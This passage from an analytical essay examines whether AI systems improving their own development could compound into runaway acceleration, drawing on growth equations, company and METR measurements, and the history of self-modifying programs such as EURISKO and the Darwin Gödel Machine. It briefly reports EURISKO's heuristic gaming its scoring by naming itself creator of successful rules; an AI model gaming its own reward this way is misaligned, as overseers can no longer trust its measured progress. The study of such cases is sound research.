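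The survey would be easy to run but could not show whether there is a ceiling. According to the formula, doubling labour raises the pace by 38 per cent if the ceiling is about 6 and by 41 per cent if there is no ceiling, and no manager can guess that precisely. An experiment with a hundred times the labour could tell the two cases apart, because the pace would be 3.9 times as fast with the ceiling and 10 times as fast without it. Only AI labour can be increased that much. If progress hardly rose, the agents might have lacked chips or might all have tried the same ideas, so some teams would also need extra compute to help distinguish these explanations.

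Ho proposes testing whether gains depend on scale by repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues on much larger models, with improvements in data and post-training included. Few groups outside the leading companies could afford this. The companies could also publish how they divide their compute between experiments, training and running AI agents, which would cost far less.

### Lambert's case for friction

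Even if chips were plentiful, the "complexity brake" that Lambert describes in Interconnects could slow the loop. He takes the idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert sees this in his own work on language models. AI agents are good at raising a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that improves one often damages another. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

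Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of 10,000 AI researchers. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so extra copies repeat one another's work. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work in parallel. If 90 per cent of a project can be divided among workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can reach ten times. Lambert adds that people will continue to decide which projects get resources. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

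A test by METR supports part of this. Cunningham and other researchers gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The test covered one narrow task in July 2026, and the curve for the agents comes from a single run.

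One reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was permanent or "just today's bottleneck". The question is a serious difficulty for his argument, because his account of today's models gives little reason to think that the limits will stay where they are. If better models could split 99 per cent of the project into parallel work instead of 90, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Better models might also have more varied ideas, or learn to balance many measures at once.

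Losses don't prevent acceleration by themselves. Fermi's pile lost more than half of its neutrons, yet the reaction grew. Jones's equation accounts for duplicated work through λ and for rising difficulty through β. Lambert may be right that λ is low and β is high, but he would need to show that the losses are large enough to keep the loop below the threshold, and he doesn't measure them.

Whether Lambert's prediction of linear progress proves right also depends on how people measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The rating is a logarithm of the program's odds of winning, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by those odds. Two people could therefore agree about how capable each new AI model is and still disagree about whether Lambert was right.

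### The time each cycle takes

Even with enough compute and little friction, each round of the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and compares the loop to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. In AI development, the equivalent step can take months.

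The equations discussed earlier treat improvement as continuous, so they leave out these steps. Ord puts the steps back and shows that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if it keeps growing past every limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many cycles, all of which must fit into a finite period.

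Shorter cycles can make capability infinite by a fixed date only if their lengths add up to a finite total. If the cycles last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, although slowly, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each cycle. If they last 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total is two years. Capability would become infinite by then even if each cycle added only one point to a score.

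Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, worked out an early version of such an explosion in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and reasoned that if AI systems doubled the size of the computer science community, it would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more AI researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much AI labour as the whole human community provided, his equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, they took about 11 years. Solomonoff didn't expect an actual infinity, and noted that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid.

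Ord tells a simpler version, which follows the same reasoning as Yudkowsky's calculation about engineers running on their own chips. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the series is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because a factory needs at least that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings are unaffected and take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ = 3.75 years. After that, every doubling takes three months:

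| Years from the start | Speed with no AI help | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | Infinite |
| 5 | 5.7 | 512 | – |
| 6 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

With the floor, the growth rate stops rising at 3.75 years and growth becomes an ordinary exponential. Speed still increases 16-fold every year, compared with about 1.4-fold without AI. The columns with and without the floor are identical until that point, so nobody could tell from past progress which path they were on without knowing how short a cycle could get.

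Growth under the floor is exponential here only because every cycle doubles capability. If the cycles stayed at three months but the gains grew from twofold to fourfold to eightfold and so on, capability would rise about a thousandfold in the first year and by a far larger factor in the second. Growth would keep accelerating, but capability would never become infinite. Ord thinks a fixed percentage gain per cycle is quite plausible, but he has no data on this.

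There seems very likely to be some limit on how short each cycle of improvement can get. Ord points out that new tools for manufacturing chips can take decades to develop and that better pretraining takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a model capable, and an agent that changed nothing else would probably soon run out of improvements. A company could shorten many of the slower cycles considerably and still not get any of them close to zero.

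### Three ways the loop could turn out

The loop could produce no acceleration, an acceleration that soon ends, or one that lasts long enough to matter. The same shortage of compute can lead to any of them, depending on r, the ratio of λ to β. Suppose that AI takes over research when its labour just equals that of the human staff, that compute stays fixed, and that Y in Davidson's formula is the research effort in Jones's equation. With ρ = −0.2, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour at first raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. This falls to 0.28 per cent when labour has grown a hundredfold and to 0.2 per cent when it has grown a thousandfold. Growth accelerates only while r multiplied by this figure is greater than 1. With λ at 0.6, the results are:

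| β | r | Growth in efficiency before acceleration ends | Highest growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | No acceleration | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 32-fold | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3,125-fold | 2.1 times |

In the first case, progress slows from the start, although with an r of 1.5 it would have accelerated if compute hadn't been a limit. In the second, the loop passes the threshold, but the growth rate rises by only about a fifth. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, a 32-fold gain is about three years of ordinary progress. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect and the temporary episodes in Burtsev's model would also belong in the second case. In the third, acceleration continues through about seven years' worth of progress.

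All three results assume that compute is a complement with ρ = −0.2. If better algorithms mean that useful experiments need less compute, as Davidson describes, acceleration continues even with an r of 1.5 until something else stops it. Whitfill and Cunningham of METR list shortages of data, experiments and several kinds of compute as possible reasons the acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

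Progress could also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the feedback doesn't speed it up further. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old rate, and people would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability.

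## When humans still make most of the improvements

AI can improve quickly while contributing almost nothing to its own development. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025. Yet in the year to March 2025, Anthropic's models went from completing software tasks that take a person about four minutes to completing ones that take about an hour and a half. Since people wrote nearly all the code, that improvement is very poor evidence of a feedback loop.

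A similar curve today could have other causes. AI might be helping people work faster, but with gains too small to sustain themselves. Or the gains might be compounding, so that each leads to a larger one.

### Why an early system's gains run out

An early AI system can usually improve only a few of the things that make it capable. Suppose a coding model can speed up the program that feeds data to the chips during training, and that waiting for this program takes up 10 per cent of training time. If the model removes the wait, training takes 10 per cent less time, and the developers can use the saved time to train a slightly better successor. But the successor can't shorten training any further by speeding up the same program. The model benefits from the network, training data and practice tasks that people designed, but it can't improve them.

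The model might still seem to keep improving itself for years. Whenever engineers switch to new chips or a new network design, they have to change the data program, which gives the model something new to speed up. Its gains then come only as often as the engineers make these changes, and would end if the engineers stopped making them.

This changes as AI becomes able to work on more parts of the system, even if it gets no better at the parts it could already improve. If each improvement makes 1.5 further improvements possible, spread evenly across the whole system, an AI that can work on a fifth of the parts makes 0.3 of an improvement in the next round, 0.09 in the one after that, and less than half an improvement in total. If it can work on 60 per cent of the parts, each improvement eventually leads to nine more. Above two-thirds, the reproduction number passes 1 and the sequence no longer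 dies out.

The defender of the attractor view on LessWrong could accept that a system may improve for years without any recursion, because AI can't yet improve enough of the whole. If so, early failures are weak evidence against later success. But someone can use the same argument to excuse any failure, so it can't be tested until people say how much is enough.

### The share of research that AI has to do

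Jones's equation gives an answer if we change the assumption that AI does all the research. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, of which AI does a share s and people do the rest. Suppose also that extra effort on one task can partly make up for a lack of effort on another. A common formula for research effort is then:

L = H^(1−s) × (C × A)^s

Here H is human labour and C × A is AI labour, the company's compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If s is 0.5, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 41 per cent instead of 100 per cent. If staff and compute stay fixed, substituting this formula into Jones's equation gives a growth rate of efficiency proportional to A^(sλ−β), so growth accelerates only if sλ is greater than β.

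With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, AI has to do more than 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75 per cent, of the research. The table shows how the growth rate has changed once efficiency has risen 32-fold, if AI's share stays the same.

| AI's share of research tasks | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | One-eighth |
| 25% | One-quarter |
| 50% | One-half |
| 75% | The same |
| 90% | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 2 times |

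The share of the research that AI must do is 1 ÷ r, where r is the ratio of λ to β. If r is 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, AI would need to do half the research. If r is 0.5, the bottom of the range, even complete automation wouldn't be enough.

When staff and compute keep growing, as they do at real companies, partial automation can make progress much faster without making it self-sustaining. If both grow at the same steady rate, with λ and β as before, handing 37.5 per cent of the tasks to AI eventually doubles the growth rate of efficiency, and handing over half triples it. The growth rate then settles at its new level. If the company stopped hiring people and buying chips, efficiency growth would slow again.

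A company in this position could truthfully report that AI had doubled its pace of progress, even though the company was only halfway to the 75 per cent it needed.

### When every task is essential

The formula gives a generous estimate because it lets plentiful AI labour make up for scarce human labour. If no task can substitute for another, the limit is stricter. Even if AI does 90 per cent of the work infinitely fast, people still have to do the other tenth at their usual speed, so by Amdahl's law again, research becomes at most ten times as fast.

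Making the AI faster soon stops helping, because the tasks humans still do limit the overall pace. Speeding up research much further requires the AI to take over more of those tasks. If humans do 10 per cent of the work, research can go at most 10 times faster, and cutting their share to 5 per cent raises that limit to 20 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first half, which can at most double the pace.

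Anthropic argues that its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" even if Claude never becomes good at judging what to research. People would spend most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that sets the direction, and Claude would do the rest. But if people's part stayed at 5 per cent of the original work and all of it was essential, the company could reach at most 20 times its original pace. The acceleration could continue past that point only if AI also helped people choose directions faster or choose better ones.

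Once Anthropic's engineers were producing far more code with Claude's help, human code review became a bottleneck. The company now also has an automated reviewer check each proposed change, and found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automation can therefore ease a bottleneck, though people would still have had to find the other two-thirds of those bugs.

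Real research probably lies between the two cases, because a team can make up for poor ideas by testing more of them but can't fix a broken training run by writing better reports.

### The tasks that AI can complete

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models was then doubling about every seven months.

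Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, while at the older rate it more than triples. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

This is strong evidence that progress is fast and has sped up, but it doesn't identify the cause. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had deliberately targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Human researchers could have produced the same acceleration without help from AI by finding a better way to train models on checkable tasks.

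METR also tried some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing may be among the last parts of AI research that people hand over. If that ability is essential, a long time horizon in programming won't make up for lacking it.

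OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents completed, unaided, real assignments from the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, when the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. Naam also finds that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

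The comparison shows that a time horizon shouldn't be read as the amount of research a company can hand over, because real assignments are often vague and depend on things only the staff know. But the two measures also use different tasks, and researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices might explain part of the rise. The success rate would go up without any improvement in the models if researchers learned which jobs suited the agents, and it would understate an improvement if they responded to better models by handing over harder jobs.

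Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 per cent of assignments to launch them and 25 per cent of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. If all these jobs are essential, the lowest success rates matter most. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that, in the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once.

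OpenAI's figures show that AI helped its researchers more than in March, but not how much faster the research became. Between May and October, the average time that agents worked for each researcher each day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days, but that measures the work put into the research rather than its results. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, eWeek reports, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the November figures record more activity without establishing faster scientific progress.

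### What AI contributes inside the companies

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

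The company also asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The models' gains depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. They do show that AI became extremely good at one part of AI research, with people setting the goal and the scoring method.

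Choosing the next step in an investigation is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI could evidently improve on some poor decisions, but it wasn't yet better than the researchers at choosing what to do next.

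In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to the company's full-sized models, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the agents' work would help train the next Claude.

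AI shows some early signs of contributing original ideas to its successors. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, Infobae reports that pretraining researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. This evidence comes from the recollections of a few staff, but it concerns AI helping to develop ideas rather than only implementing them.

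### What researchers think AI is worth to them

Survey estimates that combine all this into one number vary widely. Anthropic's research staff said in March 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The twelvefold figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack.

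Such answers depend on how people interpret the question. After the March survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question's wording and how long people had spent answering. METR (2026) recommended that the company survey more people, offer more finely graded answers and report other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

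In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, technical workers estimated on average that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

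According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By the same reasoning, having the agents is worth about as much as having 1.4 times the compute.

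These numbers are much closer to METR's survey than to Anthropic's twelvefold gain. The question was hypothetical, and a team might tolerate a loss for three months that would damage it over a year. But respondents had to compare AI with things whose value they knew from experience, so this may be the most informative of the surveys. All the surveys support the view that AI is helping, but none measures whether better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it down.

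### Whether progress has sped up

The strongest evidence of a faster pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data, held about 15 interviews, and had access to the scores of unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, those scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

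Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

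Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The public scores are good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI caused most of the speedup.

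A doubled pace could still come from a loop well below the threshold, as the example with 37.5 per cent of tasks shows. If the staff's twelvefold gain from AI applied to about 55 per cent of the work and the rest took as long as before, research would also go twice as fast. Speeding up the same 55 per cent even more could then raise the pace by at most about another tenth.

METR compared one growth rate before October 2025 with another after it, the pattern a single boost would produce. If the gains were compounding, the growth rate should keep rising. A year of scores is too short to distinguish the two, and the index includes only a few models from that period.

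METR saw a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no bottleneck that looked likely to prevent progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and people at Anthropic told it that AI was still helping mostly as an assistant. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation of the findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes a rising rate, which one year of data can't establish.

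In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

About 88 per cent of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that an engineer mostly rewrote, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. A steady index doesn't prove that AI made no difference either, because its help might have made up for research getting harder. The figures are evidence that AI assisted with the work, but they show no acceleration.

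A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. In the article, the term meant AI helping to build its successors, which could happen without progress speeding up. The remark came with no measurement, so it does little to weaken the October findings.

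OpenAI's results fall between the other two. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the same index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year across the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher, but the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also gives the pretraining loss of its models on the company's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 was on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing between 2.5 equally likely options, and the later model as someone choosing between 2.1.

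METR calculated from this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard formulas relating loss to compute would suggest a slowdown. This looks like the most dramatic acceleration of all, partly because the loss fell slowly in the earlier period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason, which the measure doesn't capture. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but thezvi doubts this.

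OpenAI attributes the acceleration chiefly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", so the fall in loss is good evidence of fast progress but weak evidence of compounding. The company says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. It thinks the balance between human work and automation could change as soon as 2027, if AI starts to find simple insights about pretraining that people have missed, as it has in mathematics.

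### Measurements that would show compounding

The most direct test would be to take the newest model away from some researchers. Suppose a new generation of algorithms is twice as efficient, and β is 0.6. The remaining research is then harder, so the same effort produces a growth rate about 34 per cent lower. For the gains to compound, the new model has to speed up research enough to offset this, so researchers who went back to the previous model would have to slow down by more than 34 per cent. If they slowed down by 10 per cent, AI would be helping, but the help would fade over successive generations.

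| Measurement | If people drive progress | If AI helps but its gains fade | If AI's gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after researchers go back to the previous model | Barely changes | Falls by less than harder research slowed it | Falls by more than harder research slowed it |
| Growth rate with staff and compute held fixed | Falls quickly | Falls slowly | Rises |
| AI's share of research work, if tasks can replace one another | Stays low | Rises but stops below 1 ÷ r | Passes 1 ÷ r |

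Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide a small version of the first test, with the exempt safety researchers as a comparison group. Safety researchers do different work from capabilities researchers, so a fair comparison would also need both groups' records from before the new model arrived. Two weeks is a short time to measure research progress, but the company could combine the results from several models.

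No leading company is likely to hold its staff and compute fixed for a year, but companies could publish how much of each they used, so that others could estimate what progress would have been without the increases. They could also identify which people or AI systems proposed, built and tested the improvements in each new model. METR received some data of this kind at Anthropic, but it isn't public.

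METR has proposed a test called the expenditure horizon, which outsiders can run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the test compares how much people and AI have to spend to achieve the same improvement. AI is usually cheaper for small gains and people are usually cheaper for large ones, and the horizon is the budget at which they cost the same. In the NanoGPT task, where human contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, the horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two made training only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI systems' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

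One such result provides little evidence about compounding, but a series of them could provide more. If the horizon grew faster with each new model than the amount of work needed for the next improvement, AI would be catching up with the difficulty of the research. If it grew more slowly, people would still have to find the improvements that take the most work, however quickly AI found the easier ones.

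## What happens when programs modify themselves

AI companies change their staff, computers and models at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of their progress comes from feedback. Programs that rewrite their own code are much smaller, so researchers can hold nearly everything else fixed, run many rounds and check whether the gains grow. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats such a program as recursive if the changes it keeps affect how it produces the next improvement.

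### Rules that rewrite rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. AM stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the areas it opened up, so Lenat designed EURISKO's heuristics to examine and alter one another.

Getting a program to modify its own heuristics proved much harder than Lenat had expected, as he and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM made small changes to short programs in the language Lisp, and because Lisp suits mathematics, the results were often sensible mathematical ideas. Similar changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Lenat had to invent a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that a small change usually produced a rule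 that at least made sense.

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat and his colleagues entered 146 concepts by hand. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into new design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

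The simulated battles gave the program a clear score, but after every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat also deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent. A later online discussion, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, includes the view that Lenat won the tournament and EURISKO only did his calculations.

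EURISKO did less well elsewhere. About 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics produced 11 useful heuristics, but no powerful ones for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also let the program modify the code that controlled its own work, and every attempt introduced bugs. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg on the Alignment Forum, one new heuristic exploited the scoring system by adding its own name as the creator of other successful heuristics, so the program used it more often.

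In the war game, EURISKO gradually ran out of things to try. It could move to another subject only after people had entered many new concepts and starting rules. Lenat eventually turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. EURISKO passes the survey's test for recursion because its new heuristics helped to find others, but this process soon faded without people to supply new material.

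Lenat also noticed that testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. Later researchers have run into the same problem.

### Proof and trial

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter approach. His Gödel machine could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the change would serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. This proof would replace both human judgment and testing.

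Nobody has built a practical program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is an improvement, so there are no rounds of self-improvement to compare. Yampolskiy (2015) explains in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that searching every possible piece of code for a provable improvement would take far too much computing. Proving that a change will help also isn't feasible for modern AI. For example, a tool that runs tests might seem certain to help a coding model, but it could confuse a model whose training didn't prepare it for that tool. Later researchers therefore gave up on proof and built programs that make a change, test it and keep it if the results are good enough.

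### A stronger and a weaker model

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to do this with language models in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They began with a short program, the improver, that prompted a model for several better versions of a piece of code and returned the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and repeated the process with the result. They scored each improver by how well it improved solutions to a small puzzle, which was to find a hidden rule from examples that contained errors. The scoring method and the model's parameters stayed fixed.

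With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds, but with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3 per cent. Yet GPT-3.5 had scored 65 per cent with the original improver, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly suggested reasonable improvements, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its changes, such as replacing random bits of text, did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver.

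An improver written with GPT-4 also did better than the original on five other problems. The score on one logic problem rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but on another only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent.

This is direct evidence that the same loop can improve results with one model and worsen them with another, as we would expect if there were a threshold. But three models are too few to tell whether the change is sudden or gradual, and the experiment ran for only a few rounds on one puzzle, so we don't know whether GPT-4's gains would have kept growing. The design also made failures worse because it kept only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite could spoil the next round. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that better software around a weak model, or a larger budget, might make up for some of its weakness, in which case the threshold would depend on the whole system. Leading models passed GPT-4's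 level long ago, so this threshold is unlikely to limit them.

### An archive of self-rewriting programs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem of bad rewrites by keeping old versions in an archive. The system started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. In each round, it chose an agent from the archive and had that agent study its own failures, propose a new feature and add it to its code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it could still edit code. The system usually chose agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being chosen.

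The agents could change their tools and working methods, but the underlying model, the tests and the rules of the archive stayed fixed. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents began to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

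The new code also helped models that hadn't been used to write it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. In one version, the first agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never produced their successors. Scores rose early, but the gains quickly tapered off. In another version, each new agent replaced the last, and a bad change made later improvements harder to find. The full system did better than both. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56, so a system that accepted only immediate gains would have abandoned that lineage.

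The comparison with the fixed-modifier version is more important, because it suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. It doesn't show that the gains would sustain themselves, since a loop with a reproduction number of 0.5 would also do better than no loop. The researchers left open whether a longer run would have produced more gains.

### A gain that reaches the model's training

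Neither the Self-Taught Optimizer nor the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the language model it used. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, could affect its model indirectly. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and a database of earlier programs provides starting points for more changes. DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to the code that trains Gemini, and it found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. This made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

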